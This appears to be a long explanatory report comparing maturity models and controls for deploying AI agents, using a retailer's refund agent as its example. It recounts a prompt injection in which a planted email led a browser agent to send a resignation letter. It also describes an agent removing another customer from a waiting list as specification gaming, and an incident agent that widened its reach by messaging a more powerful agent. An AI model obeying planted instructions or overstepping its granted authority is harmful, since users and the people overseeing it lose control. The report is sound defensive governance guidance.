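# Maturity models for AI agent deployment: levels, controls and how to decide what an agent may do

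## What a maturity level for an AI agent states

A maturity model for AI agents is a series of levels, each of which specifies what an agent may do and which controls and evidence must exist first. The lowest level is for experimental agents that run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them away from real systems and data. The highest is for agents that may do consequential work on their own because their owners enforce, record and test the limits on them. A retailer can use these levels to decide whether an agent may look up a customer's order, draft a refund or pay one out.

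### From text to action

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out by calling tools, not only by writing text. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, describes this loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting, and repeating until the task is complete or the agent needs a person. In its example, Anthropic's model Claude processes receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may find that it lacks this figure and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again, a step that no one scripted.

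A language model on its own produces only text. Without tools, as Anthropic puts it, Claude can read the receipt but cannot file it. To act, an agent makes a tool call, which is a request to another program. The model writes the name of a tool and the values the tool needs (submit an expense, hotel, 240 dollars), and the software around the model passes the request to the expense system. That system runs the request under whatever account the agent uses and returns a result, which the model reads before it chooses the next step.

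*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating agents inside companies, lists what a single call may do: read sensitive data, update a record, send a message, approve a transaction, or change a configuration. The same mistake does more harm when an agent makes it, because a reader can ignore or correct a bad paragraph, but a payment is harder to reverse. For example, a chatbot that consults last year's leave policy gives an employee a wrong answer, while an agent that then books the leave puts a wrong entry into the company's records.

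This is why permission matters much more for an agent than for a chatbot. Permissions limit the damage a mistake can do, however good or bad the model's judgement. Anthropic writes in an engineering post that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that writes to a production system. Permissions also determine whether a completed task counts as a success. Sure points out that an agent may finish its task with the right tool under the wrong authority, or answer correctly from documents it had no right to open. Permissions can differ from action to action within one agent. For example, users of Claude can let it read their calendar freely but require their approval before it sends an invitation.

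A level has to cover all four parts of an agent that Anthropic lists: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails the model works under), the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. A well-trained model with an overly permissive tool is still a risk, and the same agent reaches different data on a corporate laptop than on a private phone.

### How an attacker borrows a permission

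Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example. Atlas is a browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf, and OpenAI had trained a second model to attack that agent. The attacking model planted an email in a test inbox that directed the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent the resignation letter in the user's name instead of writing the reply.

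The agent used only access it legitimately held. It needed to read the inbox and send mail to do what the user asked. The attacker didn't steal a password or exploit a flaw in the browser. A check only on whether this agent may send email would have let the letter through. A narrower permission that let the agent write drafts but not send them would have stopped it, and so would a person who read the letter before it went out.

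OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against this class of attack and shipped it to users, but it expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved. Anthropic says much the same about defences inside the model. If both are right, whoever sets an agent's level has to assume that somebody will occasionally fool the model, and ask what the agent's permissions would then allow. *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's guide for heads of security, offers a quick estimate that multiplies scope (whether the agent could reach one file or the whole organisation) by severity (whether the result would be an annoyance or a true incident).

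### Four things called a level

Writers on AI agents use "level" to describe capability, autonomy, organisational maturity and assurance. These are different properties, and an agent can rate high on one and low on another.

An agent's capability is what it can do, and its autonomy is how much someone has allowed it to do without a person deciding each action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, gives each its own scale. The capability levels start at C1, a model that returns a result when called. A C3 system completes a task that a person defines ("analyze this dataset"), a C4 system works from a goal ("build a market analysis report"), and a C5 system could run a whole operation such as an unmanned factory. The levels of allowed autonomy run from A1 to A5. At A2 the agent only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision,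 and each action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it or some other means of limiting the harm. At A4 people set the goal and the constraints but no longer approve steps, and at A5 they write the policy and delegate the rest. Capability limits how much autonomy an agent can receive, so a C3 system can receive A3 at most, and people decide what to grant within that limit based on risk.

ExxonMobil runs two systems below their ceilings. One finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It diagnoses the cause of a gap and starts the repair job itself, which puts it at C4, but the company holds it at A3 because an unchecked repair job can corrupt every data pipeline downstream. The company does not hold it lower because staff can compare the output with the true data and undo a bad repair, though Zheng and colleagues consider A2 workable too. The other system helps engineers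 deal with about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It queries databases, reads equipment drawings and calculates equipment sizes, which makes it C3. It runs at A2, as an adviser, because nobody has an independent record to check its answers against, and a crew cannot easily undo a wrong choice of equipment once the part is down the well. These are the company's descriptions of its own systems, and it leaves a wider evaluation of the framework to later work. They show that the distinction is usable, but not whether holding the systems back prevented any harm.

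Organisational maturity is how well an owner governs all its agents: whether it knows which ones it runs, who answers for each, and what happens after an incident. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) sorted the published maturity and governance schemes they had verified according to what each one assesses. Only two assess the individual agent, while the others assess companies, development processes or security controls. A buyer who hears that a supplier is "at level 4" should ask what was assessed, because a well-run company can own an agent that nobody has tested.

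Assurance is the grounds for believing that a control works, graded by how strong and how independent the evidence is. The model by Naik and colleagues rates the quality of each control from 0 to 3 and separately records the evidence for that rating, which ranges from documentation, the weakest, to independent testing, the strongest. A spending limit that looks excellent on paper can therefore earn a 3 even if the only evidence is a written description. A reader can accept this separation while doubting the model's thresholds, which Naik and colleagues have not yet calibrated.

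A single agent can rate differently on autonomy, capability, organisational maturity and assurance. For example, a retailer might have an agent that could handle a customer's complaint from the first email to the payout, but let it only draft refunds. The agent's capability is high and its autonomy is low. The retailer keeps no list of its other agents, so its organisational maturity is poor. Outside testers have confirmed that this agent's account cannot issue a payment, so assurance is strong for that one limit. Averaging the four ratings would hide facts that a manager needs.

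### Two older ladders

Levels of this kind are much older than agents. Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), from Carnegie Mellon University, grades how an organisation runs its projects. In the staged form set out in *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3*, every level above the first has a fixed group of process areas. Level 2 has seven, including project planning and the control of changes. Level 3 adds eleven, and levels 4 and 5 add two each. Each level also requires those below it, so an organisation at level 5 must meet the requirements of all twenty-two areas. The levels in the CMMI Institute's *CMMI Levels of Capability and Performance* now start at 0, and each still builds on those below it.

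The argument for this rule is that advanced practices fail without basic ones. *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3* reports that many organisations rush to collect the detailed measurements typical of level 4 and then cannot interpret them, because their projects never agreed on what they were measuring. Processes without a foundation can also fail under stress, when people need them most. An organisation at level 1 may still adopt a single level 3 practice, and this sometimes helps it reach a higher level, but it does not count as level 3 until the other required practices are in place. Similarly, detailed logs of an agent's every action are of little use if the company never decided which actions the agent had authority to take.

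The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, define seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which grade how rigorously, broadly and deeply evaluators check a product. EAL1 means "functionally tested" and suits cases where the threats are not serious; evaluators can complete it without the developer's help. EAL4 means "methodically designed, tested and reviewed", and EAL7 requires a formally verified design. A vendor may add checks to a level but may not claim a level if any part of it is missing.

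An EAL indicates how thoroughly evaluators examined a product, not what the product protects against. ISO (2026), which publishes the same standard as ISO/IEC 15408, lists security functions in Part 2, assurance requirements in Part 3, and ready-made packages of assurance requirements, including the seven levels, in Part 5. A simple product with few security functions can therefore hold a higher EAL than an elaborate one, so a buyer must also check what the evaluators examined.

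In the agent maturity model that Naik and colleagues propose, each level requires everything below it, as in CMMI. They cite the Common Criteria as a precedent for keeping a rating separate from its evidence. However, CMMI grades an organisation rather than an agent, so even an honest, good CMMI rating is not permission for any agent to act.

### A common scale

Published maturity models for agents differ in how many levels they have and in what those levels measure. Comparing them requires a common scale, and the five readiness levels in *CAGE-1* are a convenient one.

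| Level | Name | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Experimental | Run in a sandbox only, with no production access, no sensitive data and no tool that changes anything |
| 1 | Assisted | Retrieve and summarise approved information; people take every action |
| 2 | Supervised | Prepare actions, which a person must approve before they take effect |
| 3 | Controlled | Carry out limited actions within set bounds of authority, policy, monitoring and evidence |
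| 4 | Assured | Carry out approved workflows under runtime policy enforcement, with continuous monitoring, safe failure, replayable records and periodic review |

At level 0, the refund agent works on invented complaints. At level 1, it finds the order and tells a clerk what the refund policy allows. At level 2, it fills in the refund and the clerk releases the money. At level 3, it pays small refunds itself, up to a limit the retailer has set. At level 4, it handles the approved process from complaint to payout, while a separate component checks each action against the rules before it takes effect.

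The scale is a practical way to classify agents. It describes permissions that an outsider can look for, such as whether a person must approve an action. It does not depend on which model the agent uses, so a better model does not raise an agent's level. It also has a level for agents that should touch nothing real, and it separates preparing an action from carrying it out, a distinction that many deployment decisions depend on. ExxonMobil's oil-field adviser would be at level 1. Its data-repair system spans levels 2 and 3, because A3 covers both actions that a person approves and actions that staff can reverse afterwards.

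The scale also mixes two of the four meanings, autonomy and assurance. From level 0 to level 3, the main change is in autonomy, or what the agent may do. Level 4 extends the agent's permissions from limited actions to whole workflows, but much of what it adds is assurance, through records that let a reviewer reconstruct a decision and through regular re-examination. No level fits an agent with level 3 permissions and unusually strong evidence behind them, so anyone who rates such an agent should record both the permissions and the strength of the evidence.

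Sure's framework also scores twelve dimensions, such as tool safety and human oversight, from 0 (uncontrolled) to 4 (assured). These scores describe the controls and are easy to confuse with the agent's readiness level, which is a separate scale. Sure advises that an agent reach 3 or 4 on the high-risk dimensions before it enters production. In one worked example, a finance agent receives a request to pay a vendor $75,000, and company policy requires an extra approval above $50,000. The agent scores 1 for tool safety without the framework's controls and 4 with them, because the controls block the prepared payment until the extra approval is given.

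The case is a constructed scenario, and its author assigned the scores. *CAGE-1* is an independent technical report by one author, Sure, who presents it as a framework and does not claim that it is a certification or a legal safe harbour. Sure suggests trying the method on three to five agents before wider use. This is enough for a measuring scale, but an organisation that wants to rely on a level needs evidence about its own agent.

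## Choosing a maturity model

Some maturity models grade a single agent and help a manager decide what that agent may do. Others grade the organisation that runs the agents and help its leaders decide which parts of its governance to fix. Their publishers include an independent researcher, an analyst firm, an industry association and two companies that sell tools for building agents.

### Sure's two scales

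Sure's five readiness levels, the common scale, run from level 0, an agent confined to a sandbox, to level 4, an agent that carries out whole approved workflows. Sure advises most companies to start with levels 1 and 2, and to complete a formal evaluation before running a high-risk agent at level 3 or 4. The evaluation ends in a decision to approve the agent, restrict it, require fixes first, reject it, or keep monitoring it.

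During the evaluation, assessors also score the agent on the framework's twelve dimensions. Four concern what the agent works from: the authority it acts under, the company's policies, the documents it retrieves and the memory it keeps between tasks. Another four concern its actions: whether it calls tools safely, keeps its plans within business rules, leaves the right decisions to people, and records enough for someone to reconstruct what it did. The remaining four are how it handles conflicts (for example, between a current policy and a remembered exception), how it behaves when something fails, whether staff can monitor, update and retire it, and whether it brings the business measurable value.

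A retailer's $100 limit on refunds illustrates the scores. At 0 (uncontrolled), nobody manages the limit or knows whether there is one. At 1 (manual), a clerk has to notice that a refund is too large. At 2 (defined), the limit is in a written policy, but the software doesn't apply it consistently. At 3 (enforced), the payment system refuses any larger refund the agent attempts. At 4 (assured), the company also monitors these refusals and keeps records good enough to replay them, or run each decision again to see whether it still holds. The step from 2 to 3 matters most for an agent that a prompt injection might fool, because a written rule works only if the agent or a clerk follows it.

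Readiness levels and dimension scores measure different things, although both run from 0 to 4 and call the top step "assured". A level 2 agent prepares actions for approval, while a score of 2 means that a rule exists mostly on paper. An agent's level and scores can also differ widely. The agent in Sure's $75,000 payment example scores 4 for tool safety even though a person still has to approve the payment. Requiring human approval doesn't lower the score, but a control that depends on somebody remembering to check scores only 1. An agent that only summarises documents could score 4 on several dimensions, but those scores wouldn't entitle it to make payments.

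Sure gives no formula for turning the twelve scores into a readiness level. Sure advises reaching 3 or 4 on high-risk dimensions, but doesn't specify which dimensions are high-risk for which agent. Two assessors could therefore agree on all twelve scores and still place the agent at different levels. Sure expects companies to adjust the thresholds to the risk when they try out the method. It seems sensible to adjust them before scoring, when nobody knows which threshold the agent will miss. For a refund agent at level 3, the retailer might demand scores of at least 3 for authority, policy, tool safety and failure behaviour, and accept a lower score for memory if the agent keeps nothing between conversations.

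Averaging the scores would be a poor substitute for such thresholds. Without the framework's controls, the payment agent in Sure's example scores 3 for business fitness and 2 for policy enforcement, but only 1 each for tool safety and failure behaviour. The agent's usefulness would raise its average even though nothing reliably stops it from sending the $75,000.

This method also takes a lot of work. Sure lists twelve documents and records that a mature user of the framework should produce, including a card with the agent's purpose and owner, a matrix of who may authorise what, a register of the tools the agent may call, and a record of the deployment decision. The suggested timetable for the first two or three agents is 90 days: a month to choose the agents and set their boundaries, a month to build the tests and evidence, and a month to score the agents and decide. That much work is reasonable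 for an agent that can spend money or change access rights. Sure accepts that a lightweight consumer assistant or a research prototype may not need the full set, and asks for less evidence for an agent that summarises public answers to common questions.

### Gartner's four levels

The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) published a shorter scale in a press release on 26 May, with four levels for single agents and the controls for each level.

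Level 1 agents observe. They have read-only access to defined data sources, and only the person who asked sees the output. Typical uses are summarising documents and explaining code. The controls are limits on which data the agent can read, user authentication, usage logs, and basic functional and security tests. Gartner recommends keeping these controls light because the main risks are exposed data and wrong answers.

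Level 2 agents advise people by writing drafts, recommendations and proposed actions, but they still have no write access to any system. People review all the output and carry out the actions themselves. In addition to the level 1 controls, the company tests for accuracy and invented content, evaluates the quality of the agent's work in its field, and trains users on how much to rely on it. The training is meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily. For example, a clerk who sees the agent's recommendation to "refund in full" before reading a complaint may read the complaint differently.

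Level 3 agents can write data, send messages or change configurations, but only after a person approves each action. The company needs strong security testing, a clear approval process with an audit trail, and incident procedures for each agent. Shiva Varma, a Gartner analyst, warns that without these controls, fatigue and time pressure can weaken approvals until they offer only "a false sense of safety".

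At level 4, agents act autonomously within set guardrails, and people review exceptions, logs and overall results instead of individual decisions. This level requires continuous monitoring, guardrails enforced by software, and clear ownership of the agents' behaviour. The company must also be able to reverse actions quickly and have circuit breakers that automatically halt an agent when it crosses a threshold.

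Gartner's scale is useful for sorting many agents quickly, because the level of most agents depends only on whether they can write to any system and whether a person approves each action. The release is much less useful for judging whether the controls are good enough, because it doesn't define terms such as "strong security testing" or report any trial of the levels. The top level is also very broad. Level 4 includes both an agent that pays refunds of up to $20 and one that runs the whole complaints process.

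Gartner justifies levels by arguing that uniform controls fail in two ways. Strict controls on simple agents slow work and encourage staff to build agents without permission, while loose controls on autonomous agents leave too much risk. Microsoft's *Pillar 3*, a guide to AI governance and security, contains almost the same warning. Agreement between an analyst firm and a software vendor isn't strong evidence, but a company can check its own agents for both problems.

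### The Cloud Security Alliance and AWS

The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit association that publishes security guidance. Its *Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) names four levels after jobs. An Intern reads and reports. A Junior recommends actions and carries them out only after a person approves. A Senior carries out approved types of action within limits and tells people afterwards. A Principal runs a whole domain and passes only unusual cases to people. The framework's concrete examples help readers place an agent at a level: a Junior prepares purchase orders, a Senior processes customer refunds within limits, and a Principal responds to security incidents.

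These levels match the four scopes in the *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which Amazon Web Services introduced in November 2025. The matrix classifies systems by how much they may do and how closely people oversee them. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) summarises the first three scopes. In scope 1 (no agency), a person starts a read-only task that follows a fixed path. In scope 2 (prescribed agency), a person must approve every action. In scope 3 (supervised agency), a person starts the task and the agent then acts alone, with optional guidance. Scope 4 is full agency.

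According to AWS, many organisations are least sure about the line between scopes 2 and 3. In its model, a scope 2 agent needs a person to approve each action before it happens, whereas a scope 3 agent acts by itself within boundaries. A scope 3 agent must also recognise when it lacks the authority or confidence to decide a case. It should then hand the decision to a person and explain what it tried, why it is uncertain and what the options are, so that the person doesn't have to repeat the investigation.

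### The levels side by side

The table below matches these levels to the common scale. The Cloud Security Alliance itself matches its levels to the AWS scopes. The other matches are approximate, based on what each level allows an agent to do.

| Common scale, from Sure | Gartner | Cloud Security Alliance | AWS scope | Controls expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Experimental | None | None | None | Sandbox, no production access, no sensitive data, no tool that changes anything |
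| 1 Assisted | 1 Observe; 2 Advise, if the agent only recommends | Intern | 1 No agency | Read-only access to named data, user authentication, usage logs, basic functional and security tests; for advice, accuracy tests and user training |
| 2 Supervised | 2 Advise, if the agent drafts an action; 3 Act with approval | Junior | 2 Prescribed agency | A person's approval before each action, an audit trail, strong security tests, incident procedures for this agent |
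| 3 Controlled | 4 Act autonomously, for limited actions | Senior | 3 Supervised agency | Enforced limits on actions and amounts, notices to staff, escalation of doubtful cases, monitoring, rollback, circuit breakers, a clear owner |
| 4 Assured | 4 Act autonomously, for whole workflows | Principal, in part | 4 Full agency, in part | All the controls for level 3, plus a policy check as each action runs, safe failure, replayable records and periodic review |

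The models differ mainly on whether a draft prepared for approval counts as advice or action. Gartner counts it as advice, as long as a person then carries out the action. Sure puts preparing an action at level 2, above retrieving and summarising. The Cloud Security Alliance puts drafting at the Junior level, along with acting after approval.

This difference affects security. Suppose an agent fills in a refund form. In one design, the clerk reads the form and enters the refund from the clerk's own account. In another, the clerk clicks "approve" and the agent's account makes the payment. Gartner puts the first design at level 2 and the second at level 3, while Sure and the Cloud Security Alliance would give both the same level. But in the second design, the agent's account has the power to pay, and only the approval step prevents a planted instruction from causing a payment. If that step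 has a bug, the agent can pay without the clerk. The agent in the first design can't make payments itself, though it may still mislead the clerk. Gartner's distinction is the better one here, and anyone who uses the other two models should record whose account carries out the action.

The models also differ on when some controls should begin. Gartner doesn't mention circuit breakers or clear ownership until level 4. The Cloud Security Alliance requires a documented owner for every agent and includes a circuit breaker even in its simplest setup, for Interns and Juniors. The earlier start seems right, because an owner's name is easy to record and an automatic stop is useful at any level.

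The order is reversed for security testing. Gartner calls for strong testing as soon as an agent acts with approval. The Cloud Security Alliance requires a vulnerability assessment for a Junior agent, adds penetration testing (a simulated break-in) for a Senior, and requires adversarial testing only for a Principal. Under the Alliance's rules, a Senior agent could be paying refunds before adversarial testing is required. That agent reads customer messages, where an attacker would plant an instruction, so it makes sense to test for this earlier.

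At the top of the scale, Sure and the Cloud Security Alliance emphasise different things. Sure's level 4 covers approved workflows and requires much stronger evidence than the levels below it, such as replayable records. The Cloud Security Alliance's Principal also needs complete audit trails and continuous monitoring, but it gains the freedom to negotiate its boundaries within policy and request extra privileges for a limited time. An agent could therefore qualify as a Principal and still fall short of Sure's level 4 if reviewers cannot replay its decisions.

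Only Sure has a level for an agent that should touch no real data. The other scales start with read-only access, so a company that uses one of them needs its own rule for agents still under development. AWS's scope 1 is also an awkward match, because a system on a fixed path doesn't choose its own steps and so is barely an agent in the sense used here.

### What organisational models assess

In *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), a draft released for open peer review in June, the Cloud Security Alliance combines its four job-title levels with a governance framework for organisations that own agents. The levels still grade agents rather than their owners. The framework behind those levels is an open specification in a public repository run by MassiveScale.AI, a company that also offers training, certification and help with implementation.

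The organisational part is mainly five questions that an owner must be able to answer about every agent: who it is, what it is doing, what data it takes in and gives out, where it can go, and what happens if it goes wrong. For a Senior agent that pays refunds, an assessor would look for a unique identity tied to the agent's credentials, a documented owner and a stated purpose. The logs should attribute every action to that agent and session. The company should check the data that enters and leaves, list the systems and actions the agent may use, and cap the size of each payment and the number of payments per hour or day. Staff should be able to stop the agent by hand in less than a second, as the Cloud Security Alliance requires.

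Microsoft's adoption model grades the organisation on five levels, numbered 100 to 500 (initial, repeatable, defined, capable and efficient). It applies them separately to five areas, called pillars, one of which is governance and security. Microsoft wrote the guidance around agents built with its own products, such as Copilot Studio and Foundry, but most of the governance descriptions would still make sense for agents built elsewhere.

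At Level 300, an assessor can start to look for hard evidence. The company documents its security and risk practices for AI and enforces them. It keeps a central registry of agents and an audit log, and classifies each agent by purpose, criticality and autonomy. Each class has its own requirements for approval and risk assessment, and riskier agents run in more tightly managed environments. A council or centre of expertise begins to oversee the higher-risk uses. Mission-critical agents have agreed service levels, monitoring and an escalation path, and need an assessment of their possible impact on people and the business.

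An assessor can check this by picking ten agents from billing records or network logs and looking for each of them in the registry. Picking them from the registry would never reveal a missing one. The assessor then checks whether each agent has a class and has received the approval that class requires. At level 200, by contrast, policies exist but staff apply them inconsistently, and the controls are manual. At level 400, the company automates part of its governance and lets teams approve low-risk agents themselves.

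If eight of the ten agents have complete records, the company is probably still at level 200. Microsoft's *How to use the agentic AI adoption maturity model* tells assessors to rely on evidence and to rate what is consistently true, not isolated examples. It sets no pass mark, so two honest assessors might disagree about eight out of ten. Microsoft also warns of "governance theater" at level 200, where a company adds formal processes that slow everyone down without making anything safer. An assessor who only reads policy documents could easily mistake such a company for one at level 300.

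Microsoft advises against combining the pillars into one overall score, because a strong area can hide a weak one. It recommends showing the profile of scores on a radar chart, then working on one or two pillars at a time. But a related Microsoft framework calculates an overall agent readiness score, with weights based on correlations in a survey from September 2025. For decisions about risk, the profile is more useful because it can show that a company lacks incident procedures even when its average score is high.

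AWS uses separate maturity levels for different practices. *Agent lifecycle and deployment processes* has five levels (initial, emerging, defined, proactive and optimized) for how a company develops, releases and retires its agents. Another page has five levels for agent cognition, which covers reasoning and the retrieval of information. A company can be at level 4 for releases and level 1 for cognition, so "AWS level 4" is unclear unless the practice is named. This is also vendor guidance, and the *Contributors* page lists AWS's own solutions architects and AI specialists, among others.

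Level 4 for deployment is the easiest to test. At this level, an automated check of the agent's behaviour blocks a new version if its accuracy falls or it makes things up more often than the threshold allows. If a bad version gets through, alarms trigger an automatic return to the old one. The company also has an emergency switch to shut down an agent and written steps for retiring it. An assessor could submit a deliberately worsened version of the refund agent, such as one that misreads the returns policy, and see whether the pipeline blocks it. At level 2, the pipeline runs only unit tests, which check individual pieces of code. AWS warns that these tests would never catch some faults in an agent's instructions or tools.

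AWS writes its own products into the levels. Level 3 names Amazon Bedrock Evaluations for testing agents, and level 4 makes the AWS Agent Registry the default route for creating them. A literal reading would keep a company that uses another cloud provider from reaching these levels, but an assessor can reasonably accept any product that does the same job.

The highest levels of both vendors' models also include things that have little to do with agent safety. At level 5, AWS expects a company to share its practices with the industry, and Microsoft suggests much the same at level 500. A company with well-controlled agents could therefore sensibly stop at a lower level. OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security, added its own adoption maturity model in June 2026, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

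### Matching the model to the decision

A company deciding whether a particular agent may pay refunds needs a model that grades agents. Gartner's levels are enough for an initial sort of a long list of agents. For the few that can move money, change records or grant access, Sure's levels and scores give an assessor much more to test. The Cloud Security Alliance's framework is a reasonable compromise for a security team that wants a list of controls but cannot devote 90 days to its first few agents. The Microsoft and AWS models are more useful for deciding whether to spend next year's budget on an agent registry, better monitoring or staff training.

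An organisational score, like a CMMI rating, cannot show that a particular agent is safe. It describes what a company usually does, and that agent may be an exception. For example, a retailer might deserve Microsoft's level 300 and still have a refund agent whose account can pay any amount, because someone put the agent in the wrong class.

An agent's level is an equally poor guide to its owner's other agents. The retailer might produce all twelve of Sure's records for its refund agent while its marketing department runs three agents that nobody has listed. GitLab, which makes software development tools, wrote *The AI maturity ladder* for engineering teams. Its six stages measure how far a team has rebuilt its way of working around AI. They don't determine how much human review each step gets, so a team at a high stage may still review some steps closely, and one at a low stage may let a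 single narrow step run without review. GitLab therefore advises companies to assess each team and workflow separately instead of looking for a single level.

Missing governance can rule out a level for every agent a company runs, although good governance doesn't prove that any one agent is safe. If the retailer has no one who can respond to an incident at night, no agent should pay refunds alone at night, however well it scores in its own assessment. An organisational assessment is a good way to find such gaps, and doing it once takes less work than rediscovering the same gap with each new agent.

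## Deciding which level a task calls for

An agent's level should depend on its task and on the harm a mistake could do, and much less on how capable the agent is. Whoever sets the level can work in this order:

1. Describe the task and list the actions the agent must never take.
2. List the untrusted content the agent reads, the actions it can take and the identity it acts under, then estimate the worst plausible damage.
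3. Ask, for each action, whether staff would notice an error and whether they could undo it.
4. Set the highest level that these answers allow, together with the controls it requires.
5. Check that the company's governance can support that level, and that the level respects the minimum that governments expect.

The retailer's refund agent is a demanding example, because it reads messages from strangers, looks up private orders, writes to customers and might pay them.

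### Describe the task and its limits

Some tasks don't need an agent. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, an agent is appropriate when people can state the goal and the constraints but not every step. A refund for an order that the customer cancelled before dispatch follows a fixed rule, so an ordinary program can handle it more predictably than an agent. A complaint about a broken lamp, with a blurred photo and two contradictory emails, is a better case for an agent.

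The playbook's main tool is the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a written authorisation for one agent in one workflow. A retailer that uses the same agent for refunds and for warranty claims needs two profiles. Each profile has seven sections, which cover the agent's scope, operating context, authority, controls, release evidence, monitoring and sign-offs. Teams complete the first three sections and design the controls and release evidence before they implement anything.

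The section on authority sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. The refund agent might be permitted to look up the complaining customer's order but need a clerk's approval to pay more than $20. It might be prohibited from paying into a bank account that the customer names in a message, and from changing anyone else's order. For every action with serious consequences, the team also records why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, who must approve it and who takes over if something goes wrong.

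Listing prohibited actions is useful even if nobody attacks the agent. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list. The removal achieved what the user had asked for, but the user hadn't explicitly approved it and the agent couldn't reverse it. In an August notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, linked the incident to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets a goal but conflicts with what the user wanted.

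A team can look for shortcuts an agent might take by asking what the laziest or most ruthless way to reach its goal is. For example, a retailer's agent told to close complaints quickly could refund everyone who complains. The retailer should then prohibit refunds without a matching order, and probably change the goal too.

The Forum's playbook draws on workshops and interviews with practitioners, not on a trial, and describes its profile as an early contribution to a standard. The profile is a good checklist, but completing it doesn't show that the agent is safe.

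### List what the agent reads and does

Anthropic's July 2026 guide for heads of security assesses an agent with four questions: what untrusted content it takes in, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, how much damage it could do if it went wrong, and how much of its behaviour the company can observe.

Untrusted content is anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, such as outside email, web pages, third-party documents and public code repositories. For the refund agent, this includes every complaint, photo and receipt, as well as some of the retailer's own records. If customers can type a delivery note at checkout, an attacker can plant an instruction there, and the agent will later read it from the order database.

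Anthropic advises that if an agent takes in no untrusted content, the risk specific to agents is near zero and the company should move quickly. This seems too generous, because the Australian Signals Directorate attributed the waiting-list incident to a misaligned goal and unintended behaviour, which can occur without planted text. A company whose agent reads only trusted material can worry less about prompt injection, but it still needs to answer the other three questions.

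The list of actions should separate reading from writing and include every tool, any ability to run code and any connection to the internet. For an agent that operates a web browser, the team should list everything the agent's account can do in each system it can open, not just the agent's tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, points out that such an agent can do whatever a person can do by clicking and typing.

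The identity an agent uses matters because someone has to answer for each action. Anthropic keeps its own agents near two extremes. Some have a service account, which belongs to no person and has only the access needed for one job. Others use the credentials of an employee who is at the keyboard and accountable for the result. Accountability becomes ambiguous when an agent uses a person's access in systems that the person isn't watching. If the refund agent used a clerk's login at 3 a.m., the records would show the clerk paying the refunds. With a service account, the retailer can tell the two apart and can cut off the agent without locking out the clerk.

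The retailer can calculate its worst financial loss only if the agent has a daily cap. If the agent may make 100 payments a day of up to $20 each, an attacker who found a message that always worked could take $2,000 a day until somebody noticed. Anthropic cites a Ponemon Institute report that found organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. At that pace the retailer would lose $134,000, while a check every evening would limit the loss to about $2,000.

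### A worked case from Anthropic

Anthropic applied its questions to an agent that helps its engineers respond to security incidents. The agent could read production logs that contain no personal data, open and run a Slack channel, and draft a report afterwards. The company found no untrusted content, because the logs and messages were its own. The agent could create messages and documents but could not edit, delete or change permissions. The worst outcome the team could come up with was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted channel. Every action went to the company's security monitoring system, so staff would see anything unexpected within minutes.

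On the common scale this is a level 3 agent because it takes limited actions without approval. The reasoning is sound, but other companies should be careful about copying the answer on untrusted content. Logs often record text from outsiders, such as the address a visitor typed or the name on a failed login, and an attacker could put an instruction in that text.

In November 2025, Anthropic replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 but kept the same tools, permissions and instructions. During a later incident, the agent found the root cause before the responsible person had arrived. It had no permission to change code, so it sent a Slack message to another agent that did, and asked it to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went into production.

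Anthropic concluded that companies should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on what they believe the current model can't do. The list of actions in this case was also incomplete, because the agent could message an agent with more power and thereby cause anything that other agent would do on request.

The World Economic Forum has a stricter rule, under which an agent called by another may use only the permissions that both hold. The coding agent would have had to refuse to make a useful repair, because the incident agent had no authority over code. Anthropic accepted the exchange because a person still had to review the change, and it has since made such exchanges a regular part of its incident response. The Forum's rule is the better default for a company that isn't sure every such exchange ends in a human review.

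### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

An agent needs stricter controls if it can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. An attacker could then steal data by planting instructions in the untrusted content for the agent to fetch something private and send it out. Anthropic thinks that for many organisations the most likely threat is a leak through personal agents that connect separate systems without enough oversight.

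Removing any one of the three blocks the route. Anthropic concentrates on outside communication. It recommends sending all the agent's traffic through a proxy that the agent cannot reconfigure and allowing only destinations the company has chosen. It calls this the strongest control against prompt injection. For an agent that handles email and searches the web, it suggests letting the agent draft emails but requiring a person to review them before they go outside the company.

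A list of approved destinations works less well for the refund agent, because it has to write to customers and the attacker may be one. The retailer can instead restrict the private data by having the software around the agent open only the logged-in customer's orders, whatever name the message gives. A planted instruction to send other customers' addresses would then fail, because the agent cannot read them. If the retailer can't restrict the data, a clerk should read each message before it goes out, which holds that action at level 2.

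### Ask whether staff can see and undo an error

Human approval is of little use if the approver can't tell a good action from a bad one, and being able to undo errors doesn't help if nobody notices them. Deciding whether an agent may take an action alone therefore requires knowing whether a person could judge the action and whether anyone would notice an error.

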